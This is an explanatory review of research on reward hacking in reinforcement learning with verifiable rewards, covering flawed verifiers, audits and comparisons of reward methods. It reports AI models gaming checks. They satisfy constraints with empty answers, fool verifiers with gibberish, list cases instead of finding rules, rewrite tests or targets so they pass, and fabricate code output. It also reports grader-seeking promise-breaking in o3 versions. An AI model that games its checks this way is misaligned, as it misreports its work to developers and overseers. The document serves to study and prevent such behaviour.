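*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that come with a checkable constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one of these with only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Three AI judges gave this answer 2.00 out of 10 for how well it met the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer when the request came without the constraint.

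Training on such a rule makes the problem worse. Across five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GRPO raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, as rated by an AI judge, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The error is in the choice of what to score. The program could be working perfectly, since the answers do meet the constraints.

The team's remedy uses the original model as a rough guide to whether an answer addresses the request. Before training, that model writes one answer with the constraint and one without it, and the team measures each answer's likelihood under the model given the request alone. During training, an answer that satisfies a constraint gets a small bonus if its likelihood falls between those two values. An answer above the upper value gets no bonus, because rewarding likelihood without a ceiling led the policy to repeat predictable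 phrases. The remedy kept quality at 4.59 but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, which rose only to 34.6%.

### Right answers that fail

Even a rule that measures the intended quantity makes mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems from four training datasets. The checkers' verdicts were compared with GPT-4o's, which agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

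Most errors occur because the same answer can be written in many ways. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", or 0.5π with 90°. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. On a set of general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

To recover these answers, the researchers let a small language model reconsider whatever the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, which started at 41.0% average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

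| Verifier | Best average accuracy | Did the policy hack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then a 1.5B model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the same 1.5B model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6% | Yes |

Fine-tuning made the small verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to pass with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, and the policy's real accuracy collapsed. Without fine-tuning, the verifier had a similar flaw, accepting 24% of answers made of empty symbols in a direct test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much harder to fool, both in direct tests and as a training reward.

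The results of these direct tests depend on how the tester prompts the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty-symbol answers here, but 66.8% of the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different prompts and responses, so a judge that passes one test may still fail in another setup.

### How many rewarded answers are wrong?

A false positive rate sounds harmless at 5%, but its effect depends on how often the policy is right. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, n the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong is

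$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+(1-n)c}$$

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers and 100 are correct. If the verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 5% of the 900 wrong ones, it rewards 145 answers, of which 45 are wrong.

| Correct answers | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 14% | 5% | 34% |
| 80% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
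| 80% | 0% | 50% | 11% |

The verifier's reward is therefore least reliable on problems the policy usually fails, which are also the ones where it has most to learn. The same arithmetic applies to the 99% figure from Huang and colleagues. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 99.8% of the answers it accepts are correct when the model is 80% accurate, but only 92% are correct when the model is 10% accurate.

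A policy can still learn when 31% of rewarded answers are wrong. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f, so training favours correct answers as long as

$$J=(1-n)-f>0$$

J is 0.95 in the first row of the table. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which learning can succeed fully if J is positive and collapses if it is negative.

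The last row of the table shows what could happen if the errors are not random. The policy has become much better at the task, but it has also learned which wrong answers pass, so f has risen from 5% to 50%. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in real training.

### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe several trains and whether each goes east or west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions.

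A model can pass this check without finding any pattern, by listing where each train goes ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east"). To catch this, the researchers also applied each answer to a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails. Changing the price of the pens would expose solution B in a similar way.

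Models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, used the shortcut repeatedly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which did not have RLVR training, never used it. Across all models, the researchers counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has any one of the named cars. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign of concealment, but the output alone can't establish that.

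The models differ in much more than RLVR, so comparing them doesn't prove that RLVR caused the shortcuts. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained two copies of one base model, using the simple verifier as the reward for one and the renamed puzzles for the other. Partway through training, a gap opened between the first copy's scores on the original and renamed puzzles, and it kept growing. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. All of this evidence comes from one family of logic puzzles.

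### Evidence that training only inherits errors

Other experiments suggest that verifier errors do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. For a random share p of the groups, they reversed every test result, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. This also reverses the advantages A that GRPO computes, and the average advantage becomes

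$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At p = 20%, the push is 60% of its normal strength but still in the right direction. The trained model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained without noise at every noise level up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. Real test suites repeat the same errors. In one run, the team replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.70, compared with 0.87 using a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.90 for clean training.

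*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined errors that repeat. The experiment used 250 Python tasks, each with about three original tests and a separate set of about 100 stricter ones. After fixing the main hypotheses, Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one set or the other, with five random seeds for each. Zhang then evaluated both versions on new tasks with stricter tests. The model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set beforehand.

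Of the programs that earned reward by passing the weak tests, about 15% failed the stricter tests, but this share barely changed during training. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these cases and found that about 48% were really wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. On most of the tasks with persistent errors, among programs that passed only the weak tests, the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as the trained model. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones.

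Two other model families gave similar results on the main measurements. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### Evidence that training amplifies them

The testbed *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an easier way to cheat. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can overwrite both. A hidden check records whether it solved the original problem.

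Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, so 1.2% of the examples showed cheating. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning several had started to, and two of them ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B didn't learn to cheat.

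The form of the cheating also depended on the examples. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen them rewrote the test so that it always passed. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without them changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues report that the cheating then carried over to other coding tasks.

Demonstrations can also help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a policy on the same puzzles with an additional reward, which a second model learned by comparing the policy's answers with demonstrations. Although one in ten demonstrations involved cheating, the policy rarely cheated and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the hidden check. The policy trained only on the visible test quickly learned to exploit it.

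Egashira and colleagues planted specific errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers, and trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters:

| What the verifier got wrong | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reversed some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers written in English | A longer delay |
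| Accepted numbers close to the answer | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |

When a verifier rejects correct answers, the policy can often learn to write them in a form it accepts. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected English. Accepting wrong answers does more damage, because the policy can then earn full reward without improving. Once every answer in a group passes, they all receive the same reward, and GRPO gets no learning signal from that group.

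The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. With "Certainly", the model added the word and went on to do the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. The researchers measured this difference by averaging the true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. A common trigger with a negative average tends to make training collapse, while one with a positive average tends to stop progress early. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly disappear.

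The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. A rule that accepted near misses only above the correct number, or only below it, at first rewarded fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to estimate consistently too high or too low.

### A possible reconciliation

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that the outcome depends on how many problems accept the same mistake. They start from a known result about the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If two answers to one problem have rewards r₁ and r₂, their probabilities satisfy

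$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

where π* is the ideal policy, π_ref the original model and β the strength of the penalty. When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the two answers keep the same ratio as in the original model. Suppose that model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer that passes 10% of the time. If training removes all the rejected answers, these become 75% and 25%. The policy gives the wrong answer more often than before, but it still makes up a quarter of the accepted answers. In this sense the policy inherits the error.

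Actual training differs from this ideal because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny network that learned the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong number.

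A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let V be the share of answers that pass, and suppose that m of the 64 problems accept a particular wrong number. Its advantage is 1 − V on those problems and −V on the rest. If the network gives this number equally often on every problem, and each update affects all the problems equally, the total push is proportional to

$$m(1-V)-(64-m)V=m-64V$$

When half of all answers pass, the wrong number becomes more common if it passes on more than 32 problems and less common if it passes on fewer. As V rises, it has to pass on more problems to become more common. Li and colleagues derive a more general version of this result and warn that it describes only one of several influences on the policy.

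Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each wrong number passed on only one problem. When the same wrong number passed on all 64 problems, the average after training was 16%, but the ten runs varied too much to distinguish this from no change. The effect was much clearer at three times the learning rate, where the wrong share of accepted answers rose by 60 percentage points with a shared wrong number and fell by about 10 with separate ones. With GRPO, the corresponding changes were a rise of 66 points and a fall of 10. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error made almost no difference.

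This could explain the disagreement. In Zhang's test suites, each wrong program passes on a particular task, whereas rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle, and the keywords in Egashira and colleagues' experiment worked on every problem. Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the model's errors are shared in the earlier studies. Zhang's results also fit it imperfectly, because wrong programs should have become rarer under the theory but stayed about as common as before. A network with about 100,000 parameters that writes two-digit answers is also very different from a language model.

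### Testing the verifier before training

If shared errors matter most, a developer should repair those first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, so an error count could not distinguish them. One repair targeted a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other targeted scattered errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

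Developers can look for errors in a checker before training begins. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers designed to get past a checker and recorded which ones passed. One checker took the first number in the text as the answer, so it would accept "8 looks too high. Final answer: 7" on the pen problem. Ray planted bugs of this kind in three checkers, then repaired them one at a time.

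| Checker | Wrong answers accepted at first | Effect of an important repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Requiring a marked final answer: 83% to 23% |
| Requests to software tools | 87% | Checking the values in the request: 75% to 37% |
| Python code | 55% | Ignoring printed text: 55% to 26% |

After all the repairs, none of the wrong answers passed, but Ray wrote the bugs, the repairs and the tests, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The exercise also included existing software. Hugging Face's Math-Verify, one of the checkers in Huang and colleagues' study, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct value without presenting it as the final answer, which some developers might be willing to accept. Stricter rules can easily bring back false negatives. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76% of the responses, compared with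 90% for Math-Verify.

Zhang's method is designed to find the mistakes a particular model makes. Before training, Zhang audited each task by sampling 16 programs from the untrained model and counting how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. These counts predicted well where errors would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the strict tests, compared with 2% on the others. The method needs the strict tests as well as the weak ones. A developer who has them may find it simplest to train on them directly, unless they are too slow to run every time.

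### Auditing the answers that pass

Errors may also appear only during training, when the policy starts to write new kinds of answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that these errors cannot be detected from the training record alone, even though it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and update.

The proof compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where the same verifier accepts some wrong answers. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities in both worlds. An alarm that reads only these records must therefore go off equally often in both, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on these records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

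A developer may become suspicious when the reward suddenly jumps, as it did after 450 iterations in Huang and colleagues' experiment. But that suspicion relies on outside knowledge about how fast a model normally improves. To confirm it, a person or a better test has to check the answers.

A small audit can reveal a serious problem. If 31% of accepted answers are wrong, checking nine at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If 1% are wrong, a 95% chance requires about 300 checks.

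Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training. Let g be the update that the verifier's reward calls for, and p_H the probability that the policy gives one of the errors found in the audit. Their method changes the weights θ in the direction

$$g-\lambda P_\perp\nabla p_H$$

The second term makes the audited errors less likely, and λ sets its strength. P_⊥ removes the part of this correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the audit covers all the errors, the probability the correction takes from them goes to correct answers.

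They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on data that included examples of copying the hint. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers after ordinary GRPO training, but only 2.2% were correct. The correction raised accuracy to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, and to 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. The theory assumes that the audits are accurate and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found that common mathematics checkers do reject some correct answers.

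Occasionally using a perfect verifier also helped in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Using one every tenth training step was enough when the error planted in the flawed verifier only stopped progress, but they needed it every second step when the error caused a collapse. The policy usually kept the habit that the flawed verifier wrongly rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

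### Effects beyond the task

A policy that learns to cheat on one task may behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's training environments led to broader misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe some of the same effect outside production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The effect may depend on whether the model could recognise that it was cheating. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the test-suite study looked like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not have this effect, though the study didn't test for it.

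A model might also learn to seek the grader's approval in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. Ordinary tests can't detect the tendency when the grader rewards what the developers want. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test.

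The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

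| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little. The trend was uneven across tasks. The documents themselves may also have made the models think more about honesty, since both early copies broke the promise less often than the original model.

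Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version that others had trained to hack rewards.

Better verifiers give a model fewer opportunities to learn to aim at passing the verifier instead of doing the task well, but they can't rule it out. Even if the verifier is always right, models with either aim give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

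## What do direct comparisons of the methods show?

Most of the experiments described so far test a single kind of reward, and each uses its own model, data and settings, so their accuracy figures can't be compared. A direct comparison trains the same model several times and changes only the reward.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of reward methods keeps the base model, training problems, update rule, compute and labelling budget the same. Changing the base model alone can reverse a result, since some Qwen models improved under GRPO even with random rewards, while Llama models mostly did not. The labelling budget is easier to overlook, but expert step labels cost far more than answer checks. Training outcome and process reward models on the same solutions shows how useful the extra step labels are, but a team would have to spend the same amount on both methods to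 find out whether those labels are worth the money.

The main experiment in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is well controlled. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and varies only the judge that supplies the reward, keeping the data, sampling, optimiser, rubric weights, checkpoint and final evaluator the same across runs.

Comparing a PRM with GRPO can't meet these conditions, because the GRPO run would still need a scorer and the PRM run would still need an update rule. A sound test compares step rewards with answer rewards, using GRPO for both. DeepSeekMath reports an early test of this kind, in which step rewards led to higher accuracy.

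### Five rewards for one small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, with identical settings and five different rewards. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct final number and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match the calculations in GSM8K's written solution, with a penalty for using more than one and a half times as many steps. Three hybrid rewards mix the two:

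$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

In the pen problem, the written solution has the results 12 and 8. If the check compares only results, A gets a process reward of 1 and D gets 0. B matches the 8 and C matches the 12, so both get 0.5. The process reward separates A from B, which the outcome reward can't do, but it also introduces a new error by giving a valid method a low score. Subtracting 3 from 20 four times gives 17, 14, 11 and 8, but only the 8 matches, and the length penalty also applies.

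Palandye and colleagues measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and examined the reasoning on 45 of them.

| Reward | Final-answer accuracy | Valid reasoning | Difference in length from the written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not reported | not reported |
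| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not reported | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| No training | 33.13% | 56% | 3.0 steps |

Process rewards gave clearly the highest accuracy, but also the longest solutions and the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process-only training improved both length and validity, but their own measurements contradict this. On the 45 questions, 10 solutions from the process-only model had valid reasoning, compared with 27 from the model whose reward also gave a little weight to the answer. Process-only solutions often contradicted themselves, perhaps because the reward checks each calculation separately and doesn't check whether the calculations are consistent with each other.

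The mostly-outcome hybrid did worse than outcome rewards alone, which the team attributes to conflicting signals. The difference could also be chance, because the team trained each model only once. The 10-point gap between process and outcome rewards is too large to blame on the choice of test questions, but nobody knows how much it would vary across repeated training runs.

The process reward also had more information because it used a full written solution to every problem, and the study has no run that simply imitates those solutions. This reward is also a single number per answer, so GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The experiment therefore tests the effect of what the reward measures, but not of finer credit assignment. GSM8K is an easy dataset with short solutions, and a larger model might already take the steps that this one had to learn.

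### A learned PRM and the model's own belief

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, compared an answer check, a PRM from Skywork and a third signal that needs no separate scorer. They divide each solution at points where the policy is unsure of the next token. After each part, they measure the probability that the policy would give the stored answer y* if it had to answer immediately. The change in that probability is the part's progress score:

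$$\Delta C_k=\pi(y^*\mid x,z_{\le k})-\pi(y^*\mid x,z_{\le k-1}),\qquad \tilde A_k=A+1.2\,\Delta C_k$$

Here x is the problem, z≤k is the solution up to part k, and A is the answer's reward minus the group's mean. The table applies this to three of the pen solutions, with invented probabilities.

| Solution | Probability of "8" at the start and after each step | A | Credit for the first step | Credit for the second step |
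|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.70, 0.98 | +0.5 | +0.98 | +0.84 |
| B | 0.30, 0.20, 0.98 | +0.5 | +0.38 | +1.44 |
| C | 0.30, 0.70, 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.02 | −1.28 |

C's correct multiplication gets almost no penalty and its wrong subtraction gets a large one, which is an improvement on ordinary GRPO. But B's meaningless "5 + 3 = 8" gets more reward than any other step, because it brings the policy to the stored answer. A solution's progress scores always add up to its final probability minus its starting probability, so A and B get the same total.

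Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen mathematics models and averaged the results of four tests:

| Reward under GRPO | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 41.0% | 3,772 | 51.2% | 3,620 |
| Skywork PRM | 40.7% | 3,607 | 52.0% | 3,791 |
| Answer check and progress | 43.6% | 3,355 | 52.3% | 3,121 |

The learned PRM made little difference to accuracy. The progress signal helped the smaller model most, and shortened solutions by 11% and 14% compared with the answer check alone. The accuracy gains are uncertain because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and the four runs behind each average are repeated attempts at the test. The average solution lengths are also puzzling because they exceed the team's stated limit of 3,072 tokens for its tests.

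The progress signal can't replace the answer check. On the MATH test problems, the smaller model reached 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with the answer check alone and 50.1% with the progress signal alone. Compared with human step labels from PRM800K, the progress signal had an F1 of 0.76 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the steps were correct, because if 61% were, a scorer that marked every step correct would do equally well.

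### Does learning from outcomes need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes takes only modestly more examples than learning from step labels, even though step labels give feedback on particular steps. In their main setting, an old policy has already produced n solutions of H steps each, and the learner sees only each solution's total reward. The learner estimates a reward for every step, choosing the estimates whose sums best fit the totals.

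This can work because steps recur in different combinations. Suppose a task has two independent steps, each good or bad, and the four combinations earn totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A good step must then be worth 1, even though nobody labelled one. With high probability, the error in the estimated average reward of a new policy is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

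where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the old one did.

Earlier analyses needed the old data to cover whole solutions, which is much harder than covering individual steps. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. If the old policy chose at random, each option appears half the time, so C is at most 2. But a particular sequence of ten choices appears only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Jia and colleagues showed that the step-level coverage measured by C is enough. They conclude that if step supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithm, not a basic lack of information in outcomes.

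Language models lose much of this benefit. Each new token becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so two solutions that differ early never return to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions, which raises C in the example from 2 back to 1,024. Step labels have the same problem, so the two kinds of supervision may remain comparable, but both could need an impractical amount of data.

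The theorem also allows a difference that grows as a power of the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the bound by 8, and offsetting that increase takes 64 times as much data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a task that shows how outcomes can hide the value of a step. At each of H steps, one of two actions earns slightly more, but the learner sees only a final result of 0 or H, whose average equals the total reward. With ten steps and a reward difference of 0.2, the learner would need about 10,000 attempts for the better action at one step to stand out by two standard errors, but only one attempt if it saw the step rewards.

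The result covers a fixed set of old solutions, but GRPO generates new ones as it trains. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when a model learns from data it generates itself, outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback for some problems.

Most importantly for misspecification, the theorem assumes that each outcome reward is the sum of the true step rewards. B violates this assumption because its answer gets a reward of 1 when its steps should get 0. The theorem concerns how much data it takes to learn a given reward, so if that reward favors B, more data only makes the learner more precise in valuing B.

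Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards calculated by continuing a partial solution many times. They proved that rewarding each step by how much it changes expected success preserves the best policy. Rewarding a step by expected success itself, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate, can lead to a worse policy.

### Programs, judges and preference models

A team can also keep GRPO and swap a rule-based verifier for a model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) did this with several verifiers. On competition problems, where many answers are plain numbers, average scores after training ranged only from 28.67 to 30.45. On problems with answers that are harder to compare, using a strong model as the verifier made a much bigger difference. Huang and colleagues likewise gained about two points by letting a small model reconsider answers that the rules had rejected. In both studies,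 the model only has to check whether an answer matches a stored one, so these results are weak evidence about judges that must assess an answer without one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye tried two such judges in their Python experiment, and the larger one came close to matching real tests.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers with a preference model that never sees the stored answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. For the web questions, which cover many subjects, the verifier was a small model that compared final answers.

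| Prompts | Reward | MATH | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule-based verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Preference model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
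| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The last two columns measure open-ended conversation. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the preference model lowered the MATH score by only one point and the score on the harder AIME problems by slightly more. On web questions, the same change greatly improved the conversation scores and left the mathematics scores almost unchanged. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already recognise correct reasoning to some extent.

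The labelling budgets were very unequal because the preference model had been trained on a large set of human preferences before the experiment began. An AI judge graded the conversations, and it may favour some of the same traits as the preference model. Length and formatting alone don't explain the gap, since the chat-trained policy still scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for both, compared with 62.8 for the one trained with the rule-based verifier. Because the preferences came from people, the experiment compares rules with RLHF and doesn't test RLAIF.

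Several studies keep the rubric fixed and vary the AI judge, but they don't include a rule-based alternative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the choice of judge affects the trained policy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge did about as well as both a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model. The commercial judge gave higher scores to longer answers, so the policy trained with it reached its length limit more often.

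Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, ran the largest of these comparisons, on medical, legal and financial questions. They measured how closely 12 judges agreed with three leading models, which also graded the trained policies. Agreement predicted the results only roughly. On hard medical questions, two judges had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76, but training with Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, while training with a copy of the policy's own starting model left the policy worse than before.

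Plesner and colleagues point out that agreement treats all criteria equally, while GRPO depends on how the weighted total ranks the answers in a group. A judge can therefore agree with the reference on most criteria and still reverse the order of two answers. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost about 99% less than grading with the reference models, and it came within one point, on average, of the best judge tested. But the team chose it after seeing the results, so it might do less well on a new task.

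### Agents and larger models

Programs can also be compared with learned scorers on longer tasks. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built an ORM that reads a coding agent's whole attempt and estimates the chance that it fixed the problem. They used it to train a 30-billion-parameter agent with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Their combined reward adds the ORM's score, between 0 and 1, to a test result of 1 for a fix that passes, 0 for one that fails and −0.5 for an unfinished attempt. A failed fix can therefore never get a higher reward than a successful one, but the ORM can still rank two failures.

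On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Results on three other benchmarks follow the same pattern:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and ORM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| ORM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated ORM | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

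The last ORM was about as good as the model it was compared with at picking the best of several attempts, but it was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its scores poorly reflected the actual chance of success. In an early test, Shum and colleagues found that two such scorers produced similar best-of-N gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points, but in training, one supported steady improvement and the other caused a collapse.

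The best test of credit assignment comes from Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question. One version of GRPO combined the rewards for searching and answering into a single sum at the end. Another kept them separate, so the search got its own credit. The agent answered 33.5% of questions correctly with the combined reward and 50.1% with separate rewards. With a reward only for the final answer, it stopped using the search tool and got nothing right.

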